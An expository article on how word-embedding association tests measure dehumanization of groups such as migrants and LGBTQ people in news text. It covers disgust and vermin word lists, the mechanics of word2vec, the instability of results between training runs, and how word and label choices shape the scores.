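# Word-embedding tests of the association between identity terms, moral disgust and animal words, and what they show about bias

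## Dehumanization, word vectors and the meanings of "bias"

Word-embedding association tests measure how closely the words for a social group are associated with other words in a large body of text, or corpus, such as thirty years of a newspaper or ten million forum posts. A program learns a list of numbers for each word from the corpus. Researchers then compare the numbers for a group label (such as "gay", "homosexual" or "migrant") with the numbers for words of moral disgust, or for words such as "vermin" and "rats". They often take closeness as a sign of dehumanization or bias.

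Word-embedding tests try to detect, across millions of articles, whether people write about a group as disgusting or animal-like when almost none of them says so outright. A keyword search will find the sentence "migrants are vermin" but miss a newspaper whose writers avoid such sentences yet keep mentioning migrants in the kind of sentence they otherwise use for sewage and infestation. A careful reader might notice the habit in a few hundred articles. In larger collections, interpretive reading and hand coding are limited by how fast people read, and coders agree poorly when the themes are subtle (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2019, *The Geometry of Culture*).

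### What dehumanization is

Dehumanization means perceiving or treating people as less than human. In *Dehumanization* (2006), the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that most earlier theories had never specified what humanness consists of. He proposed that people use two different ideas of humanness, and that each can be denied separately.

The first idea of humanness covers what separates humans from other animals: refinement, civility, self-control, moral sensibility and higher thought. People who deny others these qualities see them as coarse, childish or driven by appetite, which Haslam calls animalistic dehumanization. The second idea covers what is central to human nature, whether or not other species share it, such as warmth, emotion, curiosity and a will of one's own. Denying others these qualities means seeing them as cold, passive and interchangeable, like objects or robots, which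 Haslam calls mechanistic dehumanization. According to Haslam, the animalistic form typically appears in ethnic conflict and attitudes toward immigrants, and the mechanistic form in technology and modern medicine.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary people distinguish the two ideas. In three studies, Haslam and his colleagues asked participants to rate how uniquely human various personality traits were and how much they belonged to human nature. The two sets of ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated. In a further experiment on implicit associations, participants linked artists more with animals and businesspeople more with automata. Neither group is a common target of prejudice, so the result also suggests that mild dehumanization occurs well outside wars and genocides.

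Tests that use disgust and vermin words can detect only the animalistic form of dehumanization. An article that described hospital patients as faulty machines would dehumanize them in Haslam's sense but could still score low on these tests.

Dehumanization is also a matter of degree. Vaes, Dapor and colleagues (2026), in *A Process Account of Dehumanization*, stress that someone can grant a person many human qualities and still dehumanize them relative to others, and that dehumanizing a person doesn't require believing they are literally an animal. This is the relevant sense for research on newspapers, since few journalists believe that about the people they cover.

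### Disgust and vermin

Moral disgust is revulsion at people or acts that one sees as impure or depraved. Researchers have long linked it to animal comparisons. Haslam observes that people who liken others to animals tend to picture them as beasts with gross appetites or as filthy vermin that contaminate whatever they touch. He draws on work by Paul Rozin, Jonathan Haidt and Clark McCauley, who found that reminders of our animal nature (death, excretion, sex) are among the basic triggers of disgust. Giner-Sorolla and Russell, in *Not Just Disgust* (2019), add more mundane reasons for the link. Animals carry disease, most people rank them below humans, and they ignore human rules about sex and eating.

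Disgust may help cause dehumanization. In *Disgust facilitates outgroup dehumanization*, Buckels and Trapnell (2013) randomly assigned 94 participants to feel disgusted, sad or neutral, sorted them into arbitrary groups created for the experiment, and measured how strongly each person associated the other group with animals. Everyone showed some association, but it was strongest among disgusted participants, and sad and neutral participants did not differ. The sample was small and the groups were artificial, but the random assignment makes the result evidence of a causal effect.

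In surveys of attitudes toward real groups, Giner-Sorolla and Russell found that anger, fear and disgust were each separately related to animalistic dehumanization. In their last experiment, they invented a group and described it as either harmful or abnormal. Participants dehumanized both versions more than a control group, but anger mediated the effect for the harmful group and disgust mediated it for the abnormal one. They illustrate the difference with a tiger, which people fear, and a rat, which people find dirty. A writer can compare a group to wolves without using disgust words, so researchers have reason to measure closeness to disgust words and closeness to animal words separately, and to choose the animal words carefully.

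Comparisons to vermin get special attention because of their history. Haslam lists the Jews in the Holocaust, the Bosnians in the Balkan wars and the Tutsis in Rwanda as peoples whose persecutors likened them to vermin before and during the killing. *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* (Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nazi propaganda regularly compared Jewish people to rats and cockroaches, and that Hutu propaganda often compared Tutsis to snakes. The metaphor also appears in milder settings. *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) reports that after September 11 news media used it for terrorists and for political leaders of majority-Muslim countries. It cites the psychologists Caroline Tipler and Janet Ruscher, who explain the metaphor's force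 by the idea that vermin threaten us but have no thoughts or feelings of their own. A listener who accepts the comparison therefore has a reason to act against the group without pitying it.

### Dehumanization and dislike

Someone who calls a people vermin probably also hates them, and several psychologists and philosophers have argued that "dehumanization" is nothing more than hatred in vivid language. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, set out the skeptics' case before trying to answer it. Perpetrators often want their victims to understand why they are suffering, which makes sense only if the victims have human minds. Calling someone an animal to humiliate them likewise presupposes a person who can feel humiliation. Propagandists also call their victims traitors and criminals, words that apply only to people.

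People can, at least in principle, dehumanize a group without disliking it. Some European colonizers seem to have felt warmly toward indigenous peoples while believing that they lacked a rational soul. Vaes and colleagues suggest that people may also both like and dehumanize sexualized women.

To test whether dehumanization and dislike are distinct in practice, Landry and colleagues pooled 120 studies with 128,022 participants. The two correlated at 0.40, so they overlap a good deal but are far from identical. In a model that used both to predict support for violence, dehumanization had a standardized coefficient of 0.30, while the coefficient for dislike was 0.04, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Knowing how much a person dislikes a group therefore adds almost nothing to the prediction once one knows how far they dehumanize it.

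The researchers acknowledge a weakness in their measure of dislike. In 63% of the cases it captured only general coldness toward a group, which predicts support for violence much less well than hatred or open prejudice does. A better measure might have explained some of the support for violence that dehumanization seemed to explain. They therefore ran new surveys in the United States, Russia and Ukraine, Israel and the Palestinian diaspora, and India that measured hatred, contempt and other intense emotions. Dehumanization was still strongly and separately related to support for violence. Brain imaging results are consistent with this. In *Denying Humanity*, Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues (2018) found regions where activity tracked participants' dehumanization ratings and a different region where it tracked liking.

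The distinction looks well supported for blatant dehumanization, which surveys measure by having people consciously rate how human a group is, typically by placing it on a drawing of human evolution that runs from a four-legged ancestor to an upright person. The evidence for subtle dehumanization is weaker. Much of it comes from research on "infrahumanization", the tendency to credit one's own group with more of the emotions that people consider uniquely human, such as remorse or guilt. Bunce and colleagues checked the emotion words in 152 such studies and found that in 79.6% of them the uniquely human emotions were also significantly kinder. Participants who seemed to deny outsiders' humanity may therefore only have been judging them to be less nice.

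Newspaper prose is usually much closer to the subtle end, so this is a worry for anyone who studies text. It is one reason Mendelsohn and colleagues measure negative evaluation of a group separately from moral disgust and from vermin metaphors. Baes, Raszewski and colleagues do the same in *A Multidimensional Computational Analysis of Dehumanization in Incel Discourse* (2026), and note that negative evaluation and dehumanization are different concepts but correlate.

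### Words as vectors

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A program learns it from the contexts in which the word appears. The numbers act as coordinates, like the two that fix a point on a map, but in a space with many more dimensions (Kozlowski and colleagues give 300 as the minimum for a large corpus). A single coordinate need not have a meaning that a person could name. The positions of words relative to each other are what matter, and words that occur in similar contexts end up close together.

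Two words can have similar vectors without ever occurring together. In an example from Kozlowski and colleagues, "doctor" and "lawyer" both appear near words like "work" and "office", so their vectors lie close together even if no sentence in the corpus contains both. Similarly, the vector for "migrant" could end up close to the one for "vermin" in a corpus where nobody ever used the two words together. The method may therefore find associations that no one states outright, but a high score doesn't identify any particular offending sentence.

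Most of the studies use word2vec, a program that produces static embeddings, in which each word form has a single vector. Every use of "gay" in the corpus, whether by an activist, a preacher or a court reporter, contributes to the same vector. Newer language models produce contextual embeddings, with a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, computed from the sentence around it.

To measure how close two vectors are, researchers normally use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors a and b with n numbers each, the formula is

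cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the length of the vector, √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²). Two dimensions are enough to see how it behaves. Take a = (3, 4), which has length 5.

| b | Sum of products | Length of b | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 24 | 5 | 0.96 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −25 | 5 | −1 |

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Their lengths don't affect the value, as the first row shows. A value of 0 means that they are at right angles. Negative values mean an angle of more than 90 degrees, down to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

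"Hot" and "cold" are opposites, but they turn up in much the same contexts (weather, water, food), so their vectors tend to lie close together. A negative cosine therefore does not mean "opposite in meaning". Some papers report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so a higher number means that the words are further apart.

To represent moral disgust, researchers choose a list of words for it and average their vectors into a concept vector. The association score is the cosine similarity between a group label and the concept vector, or a difference between two such similarities. The difference is often easier to interpret. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) warn in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* that similarities between embeddings "notoriously lack any intuitive interpretation". For example, a cosine of 0.2 between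 "migrant" and moral disgust means very little until you know the figure for a comparable word.

### How social scientists came to use embeddings

Computer scientists built embeddings to help programs process language, and the stereotypes in them were first seen as a defect. According to Mendelsohn and colleagues, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2016 that gender stereotypes are deeply ingrained in these models. The same year, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues circulated a draft of a study, published in 2017, that took its word lists from psychological experiments on unconscious associations. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares how strongly two sets of words are associated with two other sets, and with it they reproduced a series of results from human subjects. In vectors trained on ordinary web text, flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, and European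 American first names were closer to pleasant words than African American ones were.

If word vectors absorb the stereotypes in a corpus, researchers can study those stereotypes by training vectors on it. In 2018, Nikhil Garg and colleagues used embeddings from different periods to trace the history of racial bias. A year later, Kozlowski and colleagues made the general argument for this method to sociologists. They trained embeddings on text from millions of twentieth-century books and drew a line through the space from words like "poor" to words like "rich". "Banker" and "lawyer" fell toward the rich end, and "nanny" and "carpenter" toward the poor end. They also checked such positions against the associations people reported in surveys, which many later studies don't do. Mendelsohn and colleagues then applied the technique to dehumanization, using thirty years of the *New York Times* as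 their corpus.

### Four things that "bias" can name

Writers in this field use "bias" to mean several different things. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues are unusually explicit that they mean any regularity a program picks up from data, including the harmless one about flowers, and they reserve "prejudice" for the harmful cases. Few others keep to that usage. If researchers find "migrant" closer to moral disgust than "resident" in a newspaper's archive and call the result bias, they could mean any of the following.

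- A statistical regularity in text. The contexts of "migrant" in this archive resemble the contexts of disgust words more than the contexts of "resident" do. This is a property of the corpus, whatever brought it about.
- An attitude of the writers. The journalists themselves regard migrants with revulsion. Such an attitude is endorsed, meaning that it is the writer's own. If a journalist quotes a politician who calls migrants filthy, the attitude is a reported one and belongs to the politician.
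- An attitude common in society. Many people in some population feel this revulsion, including people who never write a word for publication. Psychologists look for it with surveys, or with tests that time how quickly people pair a group with pleasant and unpleasant words.
- Unfair behaviour of a system built on the vectors. A program that uses them treats people worse because of their group, for instance by hiding harmless comments that mention migrants.

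## How word2vec decides which words lie close together

Word2vec can measure only regularities in text, because it uses only a record of which words occurred near which others. Any claim about journalists, readers or society is an inference from that record.

Word2vec comes in several versions. Mendelsohn and colleagues use skip-gram with negative sampling, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) described in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*.

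### From sentences to word pairs

The program moves through the corpus one word at a time, pairing each word with the words around it, up to a maximum distance called the window size. With a window size of 2, the word "migrants" in the sentence "The bishop said migrants deserve shelter" gives the pairs (migrants, bishop), (migrants, said), (migrants, deserve) and (migrants, shelter). The second word in each pair is called the context word.

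A standard window size is five words on each side. Mendelsohn and colleagues chose ten, on the grounds that wider windows tend to capture more semantic relationships. Ten words on each side cover most of a newspaper sentence, so word2vec pairs a group label with words about the sentence's topic. Nearer words still count for more because the program draws a random window size between 1 and the maximum at each position in the text, as Kim, Chiu and colleagues (2014) explain in *Temporal Analysis of Language through Neural Language Models*. With a maximum of ten, an adjacent word always forms a pair, but the tenth word does so only one time in ten.

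Before forming word pairs, the program discards every word that occurs less often than a minimum count set by the researcher. Mikolov and colleagues set it at 5. Caporusso, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) set it at 1 in *A Computational Analysis of the Dehumanisation of Migrants from Syria and Ukraine*, a study of Slovene news, and so kept every word. Disgust words are rare in newspapers, so a high minimum can remove some of them from the researcher's list, and the words removed may differ from one newspaper to another. A low minimum keeps words whose vectors are based on only a few sentences. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022) point out in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect* that rare words tend to get poorer vectors, while the usual bias measures treat all vectors as equally good.

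The program also discards many occurrences of very common words such as "the", which carry little information because they occur near almost everything. Mikolov and colleagues discard each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the corpus and t is a threshold, typically around 0.00001. If "not" made up 0.4% of a corpus, the program would discard 95% of its occurrences at that threshold.

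### The prediction task

Every word has two vectors, one for its role as the current word and one for its role as a context word. The word vectors start as random numbers, and training adjusts both kinds until they predict well which pairs occur in the corpus.

Skip-gram's original task was to predict the context word from the current word. Doing this exactly would mean calculating a probability at every step for every word in the vocabulary, which often contains between 100,000 and 10 million words. Negative sampling replaces this with the easier task of telling real pairs from fake ones. For each real pair, the program makes k fake pairs by keeping the current word and drawing other context words at random, with common words more likely to be drawn. Mikolov and colleagues recommend a k of 5 to 20 for small corpora and 2 to 5 for large ones.

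Write w for the vector of the current word, c for the vector of the real context word, and n₁ to nₖ for the vectors of the fake ones. The product w · c is the sum of products from the top of the cosine formula. The program turns it into a probability that the pair is real with the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1 as x grows and equals 0.5 at x = 0. For each real pair, training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

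log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · n₁) + … + log σ(−w · nₖ)

The first term is large when the program gives the real pair a high probability. The others are large when it gives the fake pairs low ones. After each real pair the program nudges the vectors in the direction that increases the total. For the word vector, the nudge is

η × [(1 − σ(w · c)) c − σ(w · n₁) n₁ − … − σ(w · nₖ) nₖ]

where η is a small number, the learning rate. The word vector therefore moves toward the real context vector and away from the fake ones, by an amount that depends on how wrong the current probabilities are. If w · c is 0, the real pair has a probability of 0.5 and w moves by half of η times c. Once w · c has reached 3, the probability is 0.95 and the same pair hardly moves w at all. The context vectors get corresponding nudges, and all other vectors stay where they are.

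The program goes through the whole corpus several times (ten in the *New York Times* study, fifty in the Slovene one). Researchers then usually discard the context vectors and keep the word vectors.

During training, word2vec multiplies a word vector only by context vectors, so it never compares the word vectors of "migrant" and "vermin" with each other. The whole test depends on the cosine between two word vectors, which is a by-product of training.

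### Pointwise mutual information

Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out what the products w · c amount to at the end of training. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) show that, under ideal conditions,

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, an older measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

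PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Here P(w, c) is the share of all pairs that combine word w with context word c, P(w) is the share with w as the word, and P(c) is the share with c as the context word. Subtracting log k lowers every value by the same amount.

Suppose a corpus yields a million pairs, and "migrant" is the current word in 2,000 of them. The context words "border", "Tuesday" and "recipe" each occur in 5,000 pairs. By chance, "migrant" would appear with each of them 2,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 10 times. The observed counts below are invented, k is 5, and the logarithms are natural.

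| Context word | Pairs with "migrant" | Ratio to chance | PMI | PMI − log 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| border | 80 | 8 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| Tuesday | 10 | 1 | 0 | −1.61 |
| recipe | 2 | 0.2 | −1.61 | −3.22 |

The shift comes from the fake pairs. With five fakes for each real pair, the program will meet (migrant, border) about 50 times as a fake and 80 times as a real pair. The best probability it can give the pair is therefore 80/130, or 0.62, and σ(0.47) is 0.62. (The calculation assumes that the program draws fakes in proportion to plain word frequency. In practice it makes rare words a little more likely.)

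All these values form a table with a row for every word and a column for every context word. Skip-gram never builds the table, but multiplying its word vectors by its context vectors approximately reproduces it. This is what "implicit matrix factorization" means. The match is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions. On English Wikipedia, with k at 5, Levy and Goldberg found that skip-gram's total fell short of the theoretical optimum by 36% with 500 dimensions and by 7% with 1,000. When the vectors cannot fit every value, training fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones.

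The result concerns a word and its context word, whereas an association score compares two words. If "migrant" and "vermin" have similar rows in the table, their vectors should presumably be similar too, since both have moved toward the same context vectors. Levy and Goldberg share this intuition but write that they know of no formal proof.

### Closeness without co-occurrence

There is good experimental evidence, though. Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde (2019), in *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling*, generated artificial word pairs to control exactly what the words had in common. They made three groups of ten invented words. In the first group, the words shared their context words. In the second, each word had its own context words, but those context words all occurred with the same set of further words. In the third, the words had neither kind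 of overlap. The table gives the average cosine similarity within each group, for skip-gram and for the plain rows of a PMI table with negative values set to zero.

| What the words had in common | Skip-gram | Plain PMI rows |
|---|---|---|
| The same context words | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Different context words that shared their own contexts | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.21 | 0.00 |

Skip-gram gave words nearly identical vectors even though they shared no context words, probably because of compression. Schlechtweg and colleagues again got a similarity of 1.00 when they reduced the PMI table to 300 dimensions by a different method. With only a few hundred numbers per word, a program has to group similar contexts together. This is usually useful. In their example, "Party" and "Government" can come out as related because one occurs with "Communist" and the other with "British", and those two adjectives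 describe the same sorts of noun.

In a dehumanization test, the link between a label and a disgust word can therefore be very indirect. A newspaper might write about an "influx" of migrants and an "infestation" of rats. If it uses "influx" and "infestation" in similar surroundings, "migrant" and "rat" can move closer together even if they share no context words. The score would be the same whether this reflects the kind of habit a researcher hopes to find or an accident of how people write about large numbers.

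The simulation also shows that unrelated words need not have a cosine of 0. In this one they averaged 0.21.

### What the pairs leave out

Word pairs don't record grammar, so "Police attacked migrants" and "Migrants attacked police" yield the same pairs, as long as the window covers the whole sentence. Mikolov and colleagues call "indifference to word order" an inherent limitation of such vectors.

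Negation does little to change which words are paired. "Migrants are not vermin" pairs "migrants" with "vermin" just as "Migrants are vermin" does. It only adds a pair with "not", a word that the program mostly discards if the subsampling threshold is low. Most researchers also strip out punctuation, including quotation marks, before training. A politician's insult, a reporter's account of it and an editorial condemning it can therefore all move a label's vector in the same direction.

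A shift in subject matter can also change a score. Suppose a newspaper uses a group label near context words about church, law, disease and marriage. The table gives invented counts for the label and for a set of disgust words, and the cosine between the two.

| | Church | Law | Disease | Marriage | Cosine with disgust words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust words | 25 | 10 | 50 | 2 | |
| Label during an epidemic | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0.70 |
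| Label some years later | 30 | 40 | 2 | 40 | 0.37 |

The first cosine is (30 × 25 + 40 × 10 + 20 × 50 + 10 × 2) / (54.8 × 56.8), which is 2,170 / 3,112, or 0.70. In the later period, the epidemic has ended and the newspaper has started to cover a debate about marriage law. The cosine falls to 0.37, although no journalist has changed their mind about the group.

The end of the disease coverage and the growth of the marriage coverage both lowered the cosine. The first change alone would have lowered it to 0.44, and the second alone, with every disease story still in the paper, to 0.59. A score can therefore improve just because a newspaper adds stories on another subject.

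This example uses raw counts instead of trained vectors. A real model uses thousands of context words and something closer to PMI than to counts, so its figures would differ, but its scores can shift for the same reason. The earlier score still has meaning. Mendelsohn and colleagues argue that repeatedly mentioning a group in grim contexts could lower readers' opinion of it, whatever the journalists think, but supporting that claim requires evidence about readers.

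### How much the results vary between runs

Training word2vec twice on the same text normally produces two different sets of vectors, because the starting values, the fake pairs and the choice of which common words to drop are all random. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) gives an example from the arts pages of the *New York Times*. Three models that differed only in their random starting values produced different lists of the ten words closest to "international", and any two lists had four words in common on average. Across the study's wider set of corpora, word2vec was considerably less stable than the two other methods tested.

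Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, asked what happens when the text itself varies slightly. They used six corpora of the kind social scientists study, drawn from two federal appeals courts, two Reddit forums and two sections of the *New York Times*. For each corpus and each of four training methods, they trained 50 models on the documents in a fixed order, 50 on the documents in shuffled order, and 50 on bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample has as many documents as the original corpus, but each is drawn at random and put back before the next draw, so some documents appear more than once and others not at all.

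Shuffling the documents added little variation beyond what the training method already produced, but bootstrap sampling added much more. The table shows the five words closest to "pregnancy" in three skip-gram models, each trained on a different bootstrap sample of opinions from the federal appeals court for the American west coast.

| Run 1 | Run 5 | Run 7 |
|---|---|---|
| viability | trimester | abdomen |
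| pregnancies | surgery | tenure |
| abortion | incarceration | stepfather |
| abortions | visit | wife |
| fetus | arrival | groin |

A researcher with only the first model might conclude that the judges associate pregnancy with abortion, while one with only the second might conclude that they associate it with prisons. No word appears in the top-ten lists of all seven runs that Antoniak and Mimno print.

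This corpus contains roughly 20 million words, more than twice as many as either of the two Slovene news corpora. The comparison is a little unfair because court opinions are long, and long documents make the results less stable. But Antoniak and Mimno found that results vary more with smaller corpora, and studies of a single newspaper or year often have to use small ones.

An association score should be steadier than a list of neighbours, because it averages over dozens of disgust words and doesn't depend on which word ranks tenth. But the cosines also varied, and Antoniak and Mimno conclude that small differences between them are unreliable, especially in small corpora. They recommend averaging over many bootstrap samples, and in notes for a talk on the paper, Antoniak puts the number needed at about 20. Mendelsohn and colleagues averaged ten models per year when they measured how positive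 the words around each label were. Averaging ten models trained on the same articles reduces the effect of the random starting values and fake pairs, but it doesn't show how far the result depends on a few particular articles, which was the larger source of variation in the bootstrap experiments.

### Comparing years and outlets

To follow a label over time or compare newspapers, researchers train a separate model on each part of the corpus. The coordinates of two such models need not match. Rotating all the vectors in a model together leaves every cosine unchanged, so the direction of the vector for "gay" is arbitrary. An association score is a cosine within a single model, so it doesn't require matching coordinates. Researchers usually align the models anyway, which also removes some of the random variation.

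Kim and colleagues introduced a simple way to do this. They trained a model on English fiction from 1850, then used each year's vectors as the starting values for the next year, up to 2009. The vectors for "gay" in 1900 and 2009 had a cosine similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.93 for "by". The closest neighbours of "gay" were "cheerful", "pleasant" and "brilliant" in 1900, and "lesbian", "bisexual" and "lesbians" in 2009.

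Kim and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the method. Training changes a word's vector only when the word occurs, so if people stop using a word, its vector stays where it was and the word seems not to have changed.

Mendelsohn and colleagues first train a model on all thirty years of the *New York Times* and then start each year's model from those vectors, so the model for 1986 begins with vectors that already reflect articles from 2015. During training, a common word will soon move away from its starting point, but a rare one may not. In 2014, only 208 paragraphs in their data contained "homosexual", compared with 3,669 for "gay". Disgust words are rare in every year. The shared starting point probably pulls the yearly scores of rare words toward their thirty-year average, so it is more likely to hide a real change than to produce a false one.

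For the Slovene news corpora, Caporusso and colleagues started with an existing set of vectors for general Slovene. They merged the inflected forms of each word, which reduced 572,261 entries to 242,262, and then continued training separately on news from the migration crises of 2015–16 and 2022–23. In *Analysing Bias in Slovenian News Media*, Caporusso, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) did the same for outlets with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers.

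Ready-made vectors help when a corpus is small. The best-known ready-made word2vec vectors come from 100 billion words of text, according to Spliethöver and colleagues, far more than any single outlet publishes. But an outlet's model built on such vectors also contains associations that the outlet never printed. If a newspaper used the Slovene word for "desecration" twice in six years, its vector would mostly reflect how other people had used the word.

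## Choosing the words that stand for a group, for disgust and for animals

Once the vectors exist, the researcher has to decide which words to compare. For their study of the *New York Times*, Mendelsohn and colleagues needed labels for LGBTQ people, a label for a comparison group, and lists of words for moral disgust and for vermin. Each choice can raise or lower a score even when the newspaper's text stays the same.

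### From a list to a single vector

The simplest way to measure disgust in a newspaper would be to count disgust words. Mendelsohn and colleagues rejected this because such words are rare in the news, and because a count doesn't show whether a disgust word has anything to do with the group. They average the vectors of all the words on the list instead, and give each word a weight equal to its frequency. If the words have vectors v₁ to vₘ and occur f₁ to fₘ times, the concept vector is

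c = (f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ) / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Rare words tend to have poor vectors, which is a good reason to give them less weight. But a few common words can then dominate the concept. The counts below are invented.

| Word | Occurrences | Share of the weighted average | Share of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| disease | 6,000 | 67.8% | 20% |
| sick | 2,000 | 22.6% | 20% |
| sin | 500 | 5.6% | 20% |
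| disgusting | 300 | 3.4% | 20% |
| pervert | 50 | 0.6% | 20% |

Of the five words that stand for "moral disgust", "disease" has 68% of the weight, and "disease" and "sick" together have 90%. "Pervert", the most reliably insulting of the five, has little weight.

The effect on the score is easy to work out, because Mendelsohn and colleagues scale every word vector to length 1 before they average. The cosine between a group label g and the concept vector is then

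cos(g, c) = [s₁ cos(g, v₁) + s₂ cos(g, v₂) + … + sₘ cos(g, vₘ)] / |c|

where s₁ to sₘ are the words' shares of the weight. The length |c| is the same for every label in a model, so the average in square brackets decides which label scores higher. Suppose that label A appears mostly in stories about illness, and label B mostly near words of condemnation.

| | disease | sick | sin | disgusting | pervert | Weighted average | Plain average |
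|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Label B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.31 |

With weighting, A looks like the group that people find disgusting. Without it, B does.

Weighting words by frequency also complicates comparisons over time. If a researcher uses each year's own frequencies, an epidemic gives "disease" more weight in that year's concept vector. Scores from different years then measure closeness to slightly different concepts.

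In their study of incel forums (online communities of men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate), Baes and colleagues describe an unweighted average of 46 words, so each word contributes about 2% of the average. But they got the 46 words by expanding 29 stems into their inflected forms, so a stem with four forms in the vocabulary counts four times as much as a stem with one.

### What the purity list contains

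The English disgust lists come from the Moral Foundations Dictionary. Moral Foundations Theory holds that people have five kinds of moral intuition, called foundations, about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). Jesse Graham and Jonathan Haidt created the dictionary for a word-counting program, according to the *other materials* page of the theory's website. The dictionary has virtue words and vice words for each foundation. For purity, the sample in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) includes the virtue words "chaste", "pious" and "holiness" and the vice words "filthy" and "lewd". Researchers use only the purity vice words for moral disgust.

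Mendelsohn and colleagues count over thirty words and stems in this part of the dictionary. A stem such as "disgust*" matches every word that begins with those letters. The Slovene study by Caporusso and colleagues used 76 terms. The purity vices fall fairly naturally into four groups, though the dictionary doesn't divide them by subject. The table shows some of the English entries.

| Subject | Entries |
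|---|---|
| Disgust and dirt | disgust*, repulsive, filthy, dirt |
| Disease | disease, sick |
| Religion | sin, sinner |
| Sexual conduct | adulter*, lewd, obscen*, pervert*, slut |

A few entries, such as "taint" and "exploitation", don't fit neatly into any category. Others, such as "sick", fit into two. In 1992 the *New York Times* quoted a man who wrote that a cover picture of two smiling gay people showed how "sick" society had become. He was using the word to condemn, whereas a reporter who writes that a patient is sick is describing an illness. Word2vec combines both uses in one vector.

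The dictionary's mixture of words comes from the psychology it is based on. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, a review of how researchers have defined purity, found that 137 articles, or 86.7% of its sample, connected purity with things that elicit disgust. The review's examples of impure acts also include incest and sex between people of very different ages, and it quotes one definition that involves suppressing "carnal instincts". A word list for such a broad concept covers germs, God and sex. This becomes a problem when a researcher calls the average "moral disgust" and a reader takes that to mean revulsion at a group of people.

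The disease words can greatly affect the measured association. Mendelsohn and colleagues note that the list contains many of them, and suggest that this is why LGBTQ labels moved away from "moral disgust" so quickly as attention to the AIDS epidemic declined.

There is some reason to include disease words in the list. In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues estimated how strongly people in past decades would have associated thousands of words with moral terms such as "bad" or "wrong". They trained a model on modern word-association experiments and applied it to historical American texts. Words for diseases had much stronger moral associations than randomly chosen words, and more negative ones. This was still true when the comparison words were about equally unpleasant, so the unpleasantness of diseases doesn't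 fully explain the result.

But a word can appear near moral vocabulary without people thinking of it in moral terms. Ramezani and colleagues give the example of "cigarettes", which might often occur near "law" and "regulation" before society sees smoking as a moral issue. They therefore calculated a separate score for co-occurrence with moral words. The two scores correlated at 0.53 across all words, but at only 0.08 for diseases, which was not statistically significant. A newspaper that often mentions a group near the word "disease" may be linking that group to something people moralize, but the proximity alone is weak evidence that the newspaper condemns the group.

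*Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* puts the original dictionary at around 32 words per foundation and version 2.0 at an average of about 210 per construct, and reports that the new version has broader coverage and greater empirical validity. Longer lists would make a plain average less dependent on any one word. They would help a frequency-weighted average less, because two or three common words can still outweigh the other two hundred.

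### Sexual vocabulary and the comparison label

A label for a sexual orientation will appear near words about sex, whatever the writer thinks of the people it names. A report on a church's teachings may mention homosexuality, adultery and sin in the same paragraph, even if the reporter finds those teachings cruel. Since "adulter*" and "sin" are both on the purity list, the subject alone moves the label closer to "moral disgust".

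The nearest neighbours of "homosexual" in the 1986 *New York Times* show how hard it is to separate subject matter from disgust. They include "promiscuity" and "polygamy", and Mendelsohn and colleagues read words of this kind as conveying sexual deviancy. But they also include "premarital", "consenting" and "consensual", none of which is an insult. That year the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution does not protect homosexual relations between consenting adults, and the newspaper printed excerpts from the opinions. Coverage of the ruling could explain some of these neighbours even if the journalists felt no disgust.

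Ideally, the comparison label should remove this effect by sharing the subject matter but not the stigma. The difference between the two scores is then more likely to reflect the stigma. Mendelsohn and colleagues chose "American", which doesn't share the subject matter. It appears in stories about trade, war and baseball, where adultery is unlikely to come up. When "gay" scores higher on moral disgust than "American", part of the gap therefore comes from the difference between stories about sexuality and stories about other subjects.

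They considered "person" and "people" but chose "American" because word vectors are sensitive to grammar, and "American", like "gay" and "homosexual", is both a noun and an adjective. They also stress that it is "by no means a neutral control variable", because Americans are the in-group of an American newspaper. Its main purpose was to check whether language about all groups was changing in the same way, and it suits that purpose better than it suits a comparison of levels. If its score stays flat while the score for "gay" falls, a general change in the newspaper's style is a less likely explanation for the fall.

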